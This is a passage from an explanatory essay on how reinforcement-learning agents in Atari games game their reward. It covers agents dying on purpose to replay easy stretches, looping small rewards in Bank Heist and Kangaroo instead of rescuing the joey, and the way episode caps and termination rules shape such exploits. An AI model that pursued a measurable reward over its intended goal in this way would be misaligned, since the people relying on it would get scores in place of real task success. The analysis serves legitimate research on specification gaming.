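The researchers ran this test only in Pong, so it is less certain how much of the result carries over to Road Runner. An agent can also die on Level 1 by mistiming a jump over a truck, which has nothing to do with forgetting. If the network does forget, though, Road Runner should be the harder case, because replaying the level still earns points and an agent that no longer expects a penalty has a reason to go after them. Pong's forbidden zone offers no reward, so an agent that has forgotten the penalty enters it only by accident.

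### Showing the agent how a person plays

Another possible remedy is to start training with human play. An agent that already knows how to get through Level 2 would have less reason to stay on Level 1. Hester and colleagues used human games to train agents on 42 Atari titles, including Road Runner. They aimed to speed up learning rather than remove exploits, but their results are still relevant.

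Their method, DQfD, first trains a DQN-style network on recorded human games alone, for 750,000 updates. Part of what the network has to minimise in this phase is an imitation error. If Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return from taking action a in situation s, and h is the action the human took, the error is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, h)

where m(a) is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for any other. The error is zero only when the network rates the human's choice at least 0.8 above every alternative. The agent then starts to play for itself and learns from a mixture of its own games and the recordings, which it never discards.

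Road Runner had the smallest set of recordings, with 5,574 decisions, or about six minutes of play at 15 decisions a second. The human played every title at least three times, so the average Road Runner game lasted at most about two minutes. Even Lobsterzelda's optimised run averages about 50 seconds per level, so most of the recordings probably show little beyond the first two levels. The best human score was 20,200, which would have placed second to last in the 2021 contest.

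DQfD scored higher than the same kind of agent without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps of training. After that, the two scored about the same, and both scored higher than the human. Hester and colleagues don't state whether DQfD ended up using the exploit. But they mention it to explain why agents outscore people at this game, and an agent that kept playing like the human would probably not have matched one trained without demonstrations.

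The method's design helps explain why the agent didn't keep following the human example. The demonstrations gave it a better starting point but didn't change what it was trying to maximise. The imitation error applies only to situations in the recordings. In situations the agent reaches by itself, it learns from the reward alone, so it is still drawn to whatever earns the most reward at its present level of skill.

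These recordings were also a weak test because they came from a mediocre player. In the worked example, demonstrations would remove the agent's reason to die only if they raised the value of a life on Level 2 above 6,000 points. Six minutes of this player's recordings might not do that, but a few games by someone who regularly gets past Level 4 could.

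## Bank Heist and Kangaroo: collecting the same small rewards over and over

An agent that dies to replay a level eventually runs out of lives, but in some games the points come back on their own, so the agent can keep collecting them without dying. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports this in Bank Heist, Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In each game, the agent found a loop that kept giving a small reward and spent its training repeating it.

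### Loops in five games

Toromanoff and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN. Rainbow combines six improvements to DQN. Rainbow-IQN is the same agent with a more flexible way of predicting the range of returns that might follow an action. Each agent played 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play. The researchers used sticky actions throughout, so these loops don't depend on perfect timing.

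In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through maze-like towns, robbing banks and dodging the police. The agent learned that a bonus reappears when the car changes level, and it collected that bonus repeatedly "until game timeout". It moves on to new levels but seems to skip most of the rewards in them. Toromanoff and colleagues don't give the value of the bonus, and they say only that the loops in the other four games are very similar.

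The table shows the agents' average scores after 200 million frames, with no limit on the length of a game. The beginner's score is the human baseline that most Atari papers use, and the records come from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game records.

| Game | Random play | Beginner | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 1,563 | 1,412 | 82,058 |
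| Elevator Action | 4,387 | none | 85,499 | 77,010 | none |
| Kangaroo | 54 | 3,035 | 13,242 | 9,567 | 1,424,600 |
| Krull | 1,567 | 2,666 | 4,697 | 9,410 | 104,100 |
| Tutankham | 16 | 168 | 177 | 288 | 5,384 |

Both agents beat the beginner in all four games that have a beginner's score, but neither gets 8 percent of the way from a random player's score to the record. In Kangaroo, the record is more than 100 times Rainbow's average score.

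The human records show that the agents' strategies in these four games were far from the best available. In Krull, a comparison between agents also shows this. Toromanoff and colleagues trained each agent on the game five times, and Rainbow-IQN scored about twice as much as Rainbow, with little variation between runs. Rainbow therefore kept settling on a strategy that another agent could easily beat. Elevator Action has no record for comparison, so the agent's loop there could be the best possible play.

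Elevator Action is also the only one of the five games in which the loop clearly lasts a long time. Rainbow averaged 13,421 points in the first five minutes and 85,499 in half an hour, about six times as many points in six times the time. The average didn't rise further without a time limit, so something must have stopped the scoring at around the half-hour mark. In the other four games, the average after five minutes was within a point of the average with no limit, so those loops must have ended by then. The "timeout" in Bank Heist therefore can't be a limit that the researchers set. More likely the game itself ended the loop, perhaps when the car ran out of fuel.

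The agents didn't always find their loops quickly. In Elevator Action, Rainbow-IQN averaged 2 points after 10 million frames and 0 after 50 million, both far below random play, but reached 43,490 after 100 million. In Bank Heist, it had 1,325 points after 50 million frames and gained only 87 more in the next 150 million, so more training of the same kind probably would not have stopped it from repeating the loop.

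Other agents score about the same in Bank Heist. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested five agents that had trained for 200 million frames, and four of them averaged between 1,062 and 1,319 points. They then overwrote parts of the game's memory while it ran, so that two police cars constantly chased the player and each bank was worth more points. All five agents scored 0 in this version, while the scores of people who had practised on the normal game fell from 269 points to 242.

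The agents had never encountered the chasing cars, so some drop was to be expected. A drop to zero suggests that they had learned a routine that works only under the usual conditions. It doesn't show that the routine was the loop Toromanoff and colleagues saw, because many other kinds of brittle play would fail in the same way.

The loops also don't seem to be bugs in the original cartridges, unlike the free jump in Q\*bert, which probably is one. *JAXtari* describes rewriting the games from scratch, working from the manuals and comparing the results with the originals. It reports that agents find identical shortcuts in both versions, and names Kangaroo and Bank Heist as examples. A bug in the original code would be unlikely to appear in the rewritten games unless someone copied it deliberately, so the shortcuts more likely come from the rules.

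Kung-Fu Master rewards a simpler kind of repetition. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson et al., 2018) describes an evolved program that mostly repeats a crouching punch. Enemies walk up to the player, so the program doesn't need to look for them. This is a scoring loop only if enemies keep arriving while the player stays put. Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN both averaged about 33,000 points in this game, nearly all of them earned in the first five minutes. The record is 1,000,000.

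### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey at the top left of the screen. She starts on the lowest floor with three lives and has to climb ladders from floor to floor. Monkeys attack her by punching and throwing coconuts. She earns points by punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching the joey.

*OCAtari* (2023), a paper on extracting object positions from Atari games, describes the aim of Kangaroo as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the baby. An agent that stays on the lowest floor punching monkeys scores points but does not rescue the baby. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, the agent learns to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next one. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents in Kangaroo "prioritize enemy-killing over child-rescue".

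Removing the monkeys shows how much of the score depends on them. Blüml and colleagues tested six agents trained on the normal game in a version with no monkeys or coconuts, where the player can walk safely to the joey. Each agent's score is the average of the middle half of its game scores, which leaves out unusually high and low ones.

| Player | Normal game | No monkeys or coconuts |
|---|---|---|
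| DQN | 9,669 | 19 |
| C51 | 7,456 | 6 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 14,269 | 15 |
| M-DQN | 13,588 | 81 |
| People | 460 | 2,431 |

The people had only 10 to 15 minutes of practice before the test, and in the normal game every agent scored at least 13 times as much as they did. Without enemies, the people's scores rose fivefold, while the agents' scores fell almost to zero even though the fruit and the joey were still there to collect. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the human improvement may have come from practice.

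The agents may still have learned to climb, but only when monkeys were on the screen, since networks of this kind often fail after trivial changes. In Breakout, for example, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball red. They also tested agents that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the picture itself. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but they too scored 0 in Kangaroo without enemies.

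An earlier experiment deals with this objection more directly. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, trained PPO, a common method that adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps, on both versions of the game. Each training run lasted 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, and they averaged the results of three runs:

| Player | Normal game | No monkeys or coconuts |
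|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the normal game | 1,838 | 0 |
| PPO trained without enemies | not reported | 0 |
| People | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Random play | not reported | 0 |

The second agent had never seen a monkey, so the monkeys' absence can't have confused it, but it still didn't learn to collect a single point. The training wasn't generally at fault either, because PPO learned to play seven of the nine altered games the researchers trained it on. The other game it failed to learn was Donkey Kong without barrels, where people could also walk safely to the end of the level.

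Random play in the normal game averages about 54 points, according to Toromanoff and colleagues, but it averages 0 without enemies. An agent moving at random near the start evidently gets its points from the monkeys and what they throw, and almost never reaches the fruit or the joey. The monkeys come to the player, so an agent can discover punching by pressing the fire button at the right moment, and then get better at it. PPO averaged 1,838 points after 10 million frames in the 2024 study and 13,525 after 200 million in the 2025 one, but in both studies it scored 0 without enemies.

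### Too little exploration or clipped rewards

Toromanoff and colleagues suggest two reasons why the agent doesn't go on to the next level. The first is that it explores too little. An agent has to try an action before it can learn that the action leads to a reward, and climbing a ladder earns no points by itself. A person would guess that a ladder leads somewhere useful, but the agent has to climb it by chance, cross the next floor and climb again before it gets any reward for the rescue.

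An example with invented numbers shows how unlikely this can be. Suppose that climbing a ladder takes ten upward moves in a row, and that an exploring agent moves up one time in six. The chance of ten upward moves in a row is

(1/6)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 60 million

At one decision every four frames, the agent makes only 50 million decisions in 200 million frames. It would probably climb one ladder about once in its whole training, if at all. The real odds are likely better because a wrong move doesn't always undo the climb, but the agent needs to climb more than one ladder.

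Rainbow explores by adding random noise to its network's weights, which can make it play differently for a while instead of making a single odd move. Toromanoff and colleagues think this is far from enough for most Atari games.

They also think reward clipping may make the problem worse. Reaching the next level may earn more points than punching a monkey, but after clipping both give a reward of 1.

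The experiment without enemies helps distinguish the effect of reward clipping from a lack of exploration. Clipping can reduce a large reward to the size of a small one, but not to zero. With no monkeys to punch, the alternative to the joey's clipped reward of 1 is 0, so an agent that found the joey would have an incentive to return to it. PPO scored 0 in that version even after training on it, which a lack of exploration can explain and clipping can't.

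Ten million frames is only a twentieth of the training that Rainbow had, and a longer run might eventually have found the joey. The result also doesn't rule out clipping as an additional cause in the normal game, though clipping can affect the agent's choice between two rewards only after it has found both. An agent that reached the joey once might still go back to punching monkeys if both counted the same and the monkeys were closer.

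A better test would keep the monkeys and start some games on the upper floors, so that the agent often reaches the joey by accident. Researchers could then train one agent with clipped rewards and another with full rewards. If both learned to rescue the joey, exploration had been the main obstacle. If only the agent with full rewards did, clipping mattered too. Delfosse and colleagues have already built a version of Kangaroo with random starting floors, but it also removes the monkeys, so it would need a small change to put them back.

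In Bank Heist, exploration must have failed in a different way, since the agent already knows how to change levels. It may never have found a long enough series of robberies to learn what they are worth, or reward clipping may have hidden the difference. Toromanoff and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

### Changing the game or its reward

Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo stops the agent from repeatedly punching them for points, but the agent still doesn't rescue the joey.

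A penalty for punching would probably have the same problem. It wouldn't help the agent find the joey, so unless something else leads the agent upwards, it will most likely learn to dodge the monkeys and stay where it is. *JAXtari* makes such a penalty easy to add, along with changes that memory editing couldn't make, such as moving the ladders.

Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys can bring an agent more reward than saving the joey. They report that lowering the reward for aggression and raising the one for reaching the joey produces a policy closer to the game's original goal, a result they credit to earlier work by some of the same researchers. The size of the final reward can't be the whole explanation, however, because it makes no difference to an agent that never reaches the joey.

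Rewarding intermediate progress avoids this difficulty, but it can create a new loop. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) includes rewards for Kangaroo that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote as code, one for each of four skills: avoiding obstacles, climbing, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. The climbing reward is 0.1 whenever the kangaroo is higher on the screen than one step earlier, and 0 otherwise.

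The reward subtracts nothing when the kangaroo comes down, so an agent trained on it alone could go up and down the same ladder indefinitely. If jumping raises the kangaroo's position, the agent wouldn't need a ladder. The fruit reward has a similar weakness. It gives 0.2 for every step the kangaroo spends at the bell, which GPT-4o describes as a way to bring back the fruit, but the code doesn't check whether any fruit is missing. A separate controller is meant to switch between the four skills, which might interrupt these loops, but each skill would still have been trained on a reward that gives points for repetition.

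The climbing reward is easy to repair. If h₀, h₁, h₂, … are the kangaroo's heights at successive steps, the reward for each step can be a constant k times the change in height. The total after n steps is then

k(h₁ − h₀) + k(h₂ − h₁) + … + k(hₙ − hₙ₋₁) = k(hₙ − h₀)

The heights in between cancel out, so going up a ladder and back down adds nothing to this total, while reaching a higher floor and staying there increases it. The agent still gets a reward long before it reaches the joey, so it no longer has to find the whole route by chance.

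Researchers can also tell the agent about the route. *BlendRL* (2024) combines a neural network with explicit rules and uses a language model to help set up the rules. The instructions for Kangaroo explain that the player must climb ladders to reach the joey, and that a player to the left of a ladder should move right. They also tell the player to dodge or hit nearby monkeys, which makes fighting a way to stay alive during the climb. The agent then doesn't have to discover the purpose of a ladder by accident, but someone has to write suitable instructions for each new game.

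## Atlantis and Asteroids: games a good player need never lose

Atlantis and Asteroids have no final level, and both games replace what the player has lost as the score rises. An agent that earns replacements faster than it needs them can play forever. Toromanoff and colleagues limited each game to 100 hours, and Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, the two agents that kept looping in Kangaroo and Bank Heist, were both still scoring in Atlantis when they reached that limit.

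### How the games replace losses

In Atlantis, the player defends a city against Gorgon ships, which fly over it in waves. According to Retro Game Wiki, a ship that survives a pass comes back lower, and in the fourth and lowest lane it fires a deathray at the city. The city has seven installations. According to Arcade History's *Atlantis [Model IA3203]*, the game ends when the ships have destroyed all seven and the player has none in reserve.

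Every 10,000 points earns the player a credit, which restores one destroyed installation at the end of the wave. In an example from the Activision (1982) manual, a player who scores 20,000 points in a wave but loses three installations gets two of them back. Unused credits carry over to later waves.

Asteroids has a similar rule for ships. The player starts with four and shoots drifting rocks worth 20, 50 or 100 points, with the smallest scoring the most (Arcade History's *Asteroids [Model CX2649]* lists the values). The cartridge has 33 one-player variations. According to *Asteroids for Atari 2600*, the first two give an extra ship every 5,000 points, while others give one every 10,000 or 20,000 points or none at all. Agents presumably play the first variation, since the console starts on it.

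Earning 5,000 points doesn't take long. In the manual for Atari's Flashback 2, a later console with the game built in, a large rock breaks into two medium ones and each of those splits in two again. One large rock is therefore worth

20 + 2 × 50 + 4 × 100 = 520 points

From the fourth wave on, each wave has seven large rocks, so clearing it earns 3,640 points. A player who loses no more than one ship every 1.4 waves will never run out. The Q\*bert agent would also have needed to earn lives as fast as it lost them, but its game never awards a life for points.

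The player can make many mistakes and still play forever. Suppose each change in the number of ships is a gain with probability p and a loss with probability q = 1 − p. If p is larger than q, the probability that a player with n ships ever loses them all is (q/p)ⁿ. Otherwise the player is certain to run out eventually.

| Share of changes that are gains | Chance of ever running out, from 4 ships | From 20 ships |
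|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | certain | certain |
| 60% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 75% | 1.2% | less than one in a billion |

The early game is therefore the most dangerous part, and a player who survives it builds up a reserve that makes losing less and less likely.

This assumes that the game eventually stops getting harder. Activision warns of faster enemies in each new wave of Atlantis, and Atari describes each wave of Asteroids as more difficult than the last. If the difficulty kept rising, p would eventually fall below one half and every game would end. The 100-hour games suggest that the difficulty levels off while the agents can still cope.

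In Asteroids, an agent's score depends heavily on whether it can reach the 5,000 points that earn an extra ship before it loses its first four. Toromanoff and colleagues trained each agent on the game five times. Rainbow-IQN reached unlimited play in all five runs and Rainbow in none. Rainbow averaged only 1,717 points, so it usually lost its four ships long before it could earn a fifth. Rainbow-IQN also averaged less than 5,000 points at first, scoring 3,262 after 50 million frames of training. By 200 million frames, it averaged 159,426 points in half an hour, enough for an extra ship every 56 seconds.

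### Six times the time, about six times the points

If an agent scores r points a minute and never loses, its score after T minutes is r × T. An episode cap of 30 minutes then gives it 30r points and a cap of five minutes gives it 5r, a ratio of 6. If the game ends by itself within five minutes, both caps give the same score and the ratio is 1. Toromanoff and colleagues recorded the scores of fully trained agents at both points and with no time limit:

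| Game and agent | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | Ratio | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, Rainbow | 129,392 | 858,765 | 6.6 | still scoring after 100 hours |
| Atlantis, Rainbow-IQN | 130,475 | 839,433 | 6.4 | still scoring after 100 hours |
| Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN | 30,839 | 159,426 | 5.2 | still scoring after 100 hours |
| Asteroids, Rainbow | 1,717 | 1,717 | 1.0 | 1,717 |
| Enduro, Rainbow | 370 | 2,333 | 6.3 | 6,044 |
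| Kangaroo, Rainbow | 13,242 | 13,242 | 1.0 | 13,242 |

The ratio in Atlantis is a little above 6, perhaps because faster waves give the agent more ships to shoot each minute. But a game can have a ratio near 6 and still end. In Enduro, a driving game, Rainbow was still playing after half an hour, but its final score suggests that the average game ended after about 78 minutes.

A short cap on game length can also hide most of what an agent has learned. Between 10 million and 50 million frames of training, Rainbow-IQN's five-minute score in Atlantis rose by only 17 percent, from 101,945 to 118,844, while its half-hour score tripled, from 261,697 to 788,006. The agent had mainly learned to survive, which has little effect on the score in the first five minutes.

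### Whether endless play is an exploit

A score exploit, as defined in 2016, gets a high score without achieving the game's stated objective. Endless play in Atlantis doesn't fit this definition, because the objective is to defend the city and the agent does so until the run is stopped. The agent's play in Kangaroo does fit, because it never tries to rescue the joey, which is that game's objective.

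The waves of Atlantis form a scoring loop in a loose sense, since each one awards points and leads to another much like it, but playing through these waves is the whole game. The Kangaroo loop is an exploit because the agent repeats it instead of pursuing the game's intended goal.

Asteroids is probably like Atlantis, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it. UFOs are worth 1,000 points each in the variations that have them. An agent could leave one rock on the screen to keep the next wave from starting, then wait for UFOs to shoot. To score 159,426 points in half an hour, Rainbow-IQN would need to clear a wave of seven rocks every 41 seconds or shoot a UFO every 11 seconds. Clearing waves seems more likely, but Toromanoff and colleagues don't describe how the agent played.

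### People who farm points

People who compete for high scores have argued about the same distinction for years. They call scoring without progressing leeching, point-pressing or hunting. A January 2024 article in Old School Gamer Magazine quotes the rule at Twin Galaxies, the records website, which defines leeching as scoring through activities that "do not contribute to progressing to the next stage, screen or level" while the player is free to progress. This rule allows clearing waves in Atlantis but would not allow punching monkeys at the bottom of Kangaroo.

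The article's example is P.O.W., a fighting game in which the player can go through doorways to find more enemies. The enemies return each time the player re-enters, so a player could beat the same two at the first doorway until the score counter reached its maximum. Many games have their own limit on how often a player may re-enter such places. The writer, who holds a record in P.O.W., nevertheless calls the ban the "most ambiguous and subjective rule in the scoring world". Arcade players have similar rules, and a TASVideos forum post mentions one against endlessly repeating the last stage before the final boss of Ghouls 'n Ghosts.

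Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* allows point-pressing as long as the player doesn't exploit a glitch. It lists an Infiltrate score of 2,043,600 by a player who sat in the lower-left corner and fired continuously. The best score listed without point-pressing is 100,250.

Krull is more surprising, because it is one of the five games in which Toromanoff and colleagues found their agents looping. They used the Twin Galaxies record of 104,100 points for comparison, but the Compendium lists a record of 1,006,680, with "heavy use of point-pressing". Rainbow's 4,697 points are poor by either standard, but the larger record suggests that an expert who wants points in Krull should also repeat something, so the agent's mistake may have been to settle on a bad loop.

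High scores also depend on endurance. The Compendium's record for Asteroids, 10,506,650, took 40 hours. A reviewer on MobyGames complains that an extra ship every 5,000 points makes the game "more of an endurance test than skill in some ways". A large reserve of ships lets a tired player lose several without ending the game. At the rate it scores in half an hour, Rainbow-IQN would pass the record in about 33 hours, but this is weak evidence of superhuman skill because an agent doesn't get tired.

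Twin Galaxies has a separate category, played under tournament settings, that removes endurance as a factor. The score counts only until the player loses a fifth life, even if the player has earned more.

People also sacrifice lives for points, as the Road Runner agent does. The arcade version of Donkey Kong effectively ends at level 22, where a bug leaves the player too little time to finish the first screen. Spare lives are useless there, so players chasing a record use them up just before level 22, dying on purpose to replay a screen and collect its points again.

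Saunders and colleagues remarked that a human would never get stuck repeating the Road Runner trick. The records are consistent with this, but they show that people will repeat a trick for hours if it earns points and the rules allow it. A Donkey Kong expert throws lives away knowing there is nothing left to reach, whereas the Road Runner agent does it with most of the game still ahead because it hasn't learned to score there.

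### A time limit or a limit on scoring nothing

Researchers have to stop an endless game somehow, and they disagree about the rule. Most use an episode cap of 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues want no cap, for three main reasons:

- **Good agents become impossible to compare.** Several of the best agents had almost the same published score in Atlantis, because all of them survived until the cap.
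- **Human records took hours.** Nobody could have set them in 30 minutes.
- **Caps cause mistakes.** The paper that introduced PPO, the training method tested in Kangaroo, reported 2,311,815 points in Atlantis. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this almost certainly wrong, because it seems impossible in 30 minutes. At Rainbow's pace it would take about 81.

Letting episodes run without a limit doesn't work either, because a bug in the emulator can leave BattleZone, and occasionally Yars' Revenge, stuck. More than 20 hours of random actions in a stuck game neither scored a point nor ended it. One such game can ruin a whole training run, so Toromanoff and colleagues stop an episode after five minutes without any reward, and otherwise after 100 hours.

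Fan (2021) defends the 30-minute cap in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calling the proposal to drop it "unreasonable" because an agent can circle forever in games like Kangaroo. Fan also likes that the cap rewards scoring quickly as well as scoring a lot.

Kangaroo is a poor example for this argument, at least with Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, which scored nothing after the first five minutes. Either the game was over by then, or the agents were circling without reward and the five-minute rule stopped them. The objection applies to a loop that keeps giving rewards. An agent that collects one small reward every four minutes would never trigger the rule and could continue for the full 100 hours.

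Defender may be a case of this. Both agents were still scoring after 100 hours, but Rainbow averaged 18,525 points in the first five minutes and only about 12,500 more in the next 25. Perhaps it survived by playing in a way that scores very slowly, or most of its games may have ended early while a few went on. The game also has a score-counter bug that makes averages unreliable.

The two rules treat the main cases like this:

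| What happens in the game | 30-minute cap | Five minutes without reward |
|---|---|---|
| The emulator gets stuck | stops it, after up to half an hour | stops it after five minutes |
| The agent refuses to serve in Tennis | stops it after half an hour | stops it after five minutes |
| The agent repeats a loop that pays every few seconds | stops it, but the points count | lets it run |
| The agent defends Atlantis well | stops it | lets it run |
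| The agent explores for six minutes before its next reward | lets it run | stops it |

Neither rule distinguishes the loop from the good defence, because time and reward look the same in both. Twin Galaxies' ban on leeching does, but it requires a judge who knows what counts as progress in each game. The ALE's designers wanted agents to play without game-specific information, and such a rule would add some to the test.

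The tournament limit of five lives is easier to automate, since the ALE reports the number of lives in many games. It would end an Asteroids game after five lost ships and so measure how well the agent uses each one. It wouldn't stop a loop that uses up no lives, such as the repeated jump in Q\*bert.

Dropping the time cap doesn't remove the need for an arbitrary limit. When Toromanoff and colleagues averaged scores across games, they had to count each endless game as twice the human record, because an infinite score would have made the average infinite. The choice of cap matters much less in most games than in Atlantis. On a scale where random play is 0 percent and the human record is 100 percent, Toromanoff and colleagues found that going from a five-minute cap to no cap raised Rainbow's mean score from 14.9 to 24.5 percent, but its median only from 2.4 to 2.8 percent.

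A cap also has little effect on what most agents learn. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 looks only seconds ahead, and the screen doesn't show when the half hour is nearly up. The agent will run the same loop under either rule, and only its reported score will differ.

The length of the cap matters more for methods that rank whole games by their total score, like the evolution strategy that produced the Q\*bert agent. Suppose a loop earns 300 points a minute, while playing on earns 100 a minute for the first ten minutes and 500 a minute after that. The loop scores 1,500 points to 500 under a five-minute cap, but playing on scores 11,000 to 9,000 under a 30-minute cap. The two are equal at 20 minutes, so a shorter cap favors the loop even if the researcher didn't intend it to.

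## Montezuma's Revenge: what counts as the end of a game in training

Agents die often in Montezuma's Revenge, so researchers have to decide which deaths end a training episode. They can end it at every lost life, only at game over, or at neither. The choice determines how much future reward an agent loses by dying, and so whether it can learn to die on purpose.

### A game with few rewards

The player explores an underground maze full of traps. According to Bellemare and colleagues, the game has three levels of 24 rooms each, arranged like a pyramid. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. The player has five lives, according to *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a software package for training agents.

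Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. An agent moving at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

The rewards that do exist can also lead an agent away from finishing the level. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for them and leave two easier doors shut, even though opening those would earn points immediately.

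Because the score gives little guidance, researchers often add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. Bellemare and colleagues made the bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent had seen a screen. Since exact screens rarely repeat, the researchers estimated that number from how well a statistical model could predict the screen. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it.

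### Ending the episode at each lost life

An agent like DQN learns by adjusting its estimate of how much reward will follow an action. After each action it moves the estimate towards

reward received + γ × (estimated value of the next screen)

Wherever training marks the end of an episode, the agent drops the term for future reward and uses only the reward received, because nothing more can follow in that episode.

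Mnih and colleagues trained the original DQN with life-loss termination, which treats every lost life as the end of the game. Points from the next life therefore never raise the value of the agent's actions before it died.

Suppose an agent expects 50 more points if it survives, and 40 if it dies and continues from where the game puts it back. Ignoring discounting, dying loses it 10 points, but with life-loss termination the agent learns that dying loses it 50. If the numbers were reversed, as in Road Runner when the agent can replay an easy stretch, dying would gain it 10 points, but the agent would still learn that dying loses it 40. It can't learn to give up a life for later points, which is why Chrabaszcz and colleagues let their Q\*bert episodes run through all the lives.

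According to Machado and colleagues, Double DQN was trained with episodes that ended when the agent lost a life. Its Road Runner agent therefore also reached its score with no incentive to die on Level 1.

In Montezuma's Revenge, ending a training episode whenever the agent loses a life greatly exaggerates the harm of most deaths. Burda and colleagues plot one game in which their agent reached a torch for the first time. It passed through 17 rooms, collected keys, gems, a sword and an amulet, opened two doors, and lost four lives. Its progress carried over from one life to the next, so each death set it back far less than losing everything that came afterwards would have.

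Bellemare and colleagues tested both rules with A3C+, their agent with an exploration bonus. These are its average scores after 200 million frames:

| Version of the game | Episode ends at each lost life | Episode ends at game over |
|---|---|---|
| With sticky actions | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| Without sticky actions | 273.70 | 273.70 |

With sticky actions, the agent scored about eight times as much when episodes ended only at game over as when they ended at each lost life. Its best score was 3,600 when episodes continued until game over, compared with 500 when they ended at a lost life.

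The two scores without sticky actions are almost certainly a misprint, since two separate training experiments are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal place. The paper describes its sticky-action experiments as ending episodes only at game over, but its full list of scores gives 142.50 for this game, the figure for life-loss termination. Either that entry is wrong or all the scores in the column come from agents trained with life-loss termination. If the whole column does, the two A3C scores in Road Runner compared earlier both come from agents with no reason to sacrifice a life, but the Double DQN score is unaffected.

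Results in Montezuma's Revenge also vary a lot between training runs. Burda and colleagues got very different results when they repeated an experiment with ten runs instead of five, which they attribute to early choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room. Bellemare and colleagues call their finding anecdotal. The gap in the first row is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is unreliable.

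They attribute the gap to the difference between losing a life and starting a new episode. The exploration bonus may have widened it. When training treats a lost life as the end of the game, it cuts off all later bonuses and points, so the agent learns to undervalue a risky trip to a new room, even if it could try again with its next life. In a maze full of traps, that would discourage the exploration the bonus is meant to encourage.

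Ending a training episode when the agent loses a life can help in other games. Castro and colleagues compared this rule with ending only at game over, using five runs per setting, and found that it improved scores in some of the simpler games. The choice sometimes made a dramatic difference, though less so for DQN than for its successors. Castro and colleagues rely on Bellemare and colleagues for the claim that the rule hurts in other games, so the evidence of harm still comes mainly from Montezuma's Revenge. Their software leaves the rule off by default, following the advice of Machado and colleagues to use only game over.

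### Ending the episode at game over

If a training episode ends only at game over, an agent can learn the value of each life, including whether to sacrifice it. However, the agent often has difficulty learning that losing a life matters, which is the problem that ending the episode at each lost life was meant to fix.

An agent whose return stops at game over treats its final death as a complete loss. Burda and colleagues illustrate this with a player called Alice, who is curious about what may be a secret room and attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach it, though she will probably lose her last life. If she were such an agent, failure would make her future return exactly zero, and she might be too cautious to try. In reality she can start another game, losing only the time it takes to play back to the same place.

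The same reasoning applies to an agent in training, which will play thousands more games. Its discoveries in one game are useful in later ones, so treating game over as the end makes it undervalue risky exploration.

### Letting the return continue into the next game

A game can restart without ending the agent's return. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets* (2025), a paper on simulated robots, distinguishes putting the robot back at its starting position from ending the episode. Researchers can treat a game's restart as an ordinary step from the last screen of one game to the first screen of the next. The agent's update then includes the estimated value of the next screen even at game over.

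Burda and colleagues warn that if training doesn't treat "game over" as the end, an agent learning from the score could find a reward near the start, lose all its lives on purpose, and collect the same reward again in the next game, in "an endless cycle". They didn't train an agent to test this.

An example with invented numbers shows when the cycle would be attractive. Suppose an agent picks up a 100-point key, throws away its lives, starts again and has the key once more 250 decisions later. When it has just picked up one key, all the later keys together are worth

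100 × (γ²⁵⁰ + γ⁵⁰⁰ + γ⁷⁵⁰ + …) = 100 × γ²⁵⁰ / (1 − γ²⁵⁰)

With γ = 0.99 this is about 9 points, so almost any other reward within reach would be better. With γ = 0.999 it is about 352 points, and the agent would have to expect a lot of points from the rest of the maze to keep playing. Burda and colleagues found that raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved their agent's results in this game. The higher discount factor helps an agent pursue distant rewards, but it would also make restarting more attractive.

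The agent probably wouldn't restart straight after the first key if it knew how to reach more rewards nearby. It would be more likely to restart later, once it had collected everything it could reliably get. Burda and colleagues report that at that point their agent often jumps back and forth over a moving skull, steps between laser gates, and gets on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that it still earns a bonus for these dangerous situations because they remain relatively unfamiliar to it. If its score reward had continued past game over, it could also have died to make all the known rewards available again.

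### Separate endings for points and novelty

Burda and colleagues treated the two kinds of reward differently so that their agent would look for new rooms across many games without having a reason to collect the first key over and over.

The exploration bonus uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second trains on the screens the agent has visited to predict those numbers. It predicts badly on unfamiliar screens, and the bonus is the size of its error. As the agent keeps returning to a place, the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks.

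The agent then keeps two estimates of future reward, one for the score and one for the bonus, and adds them together:

V = V_score + V_novelty

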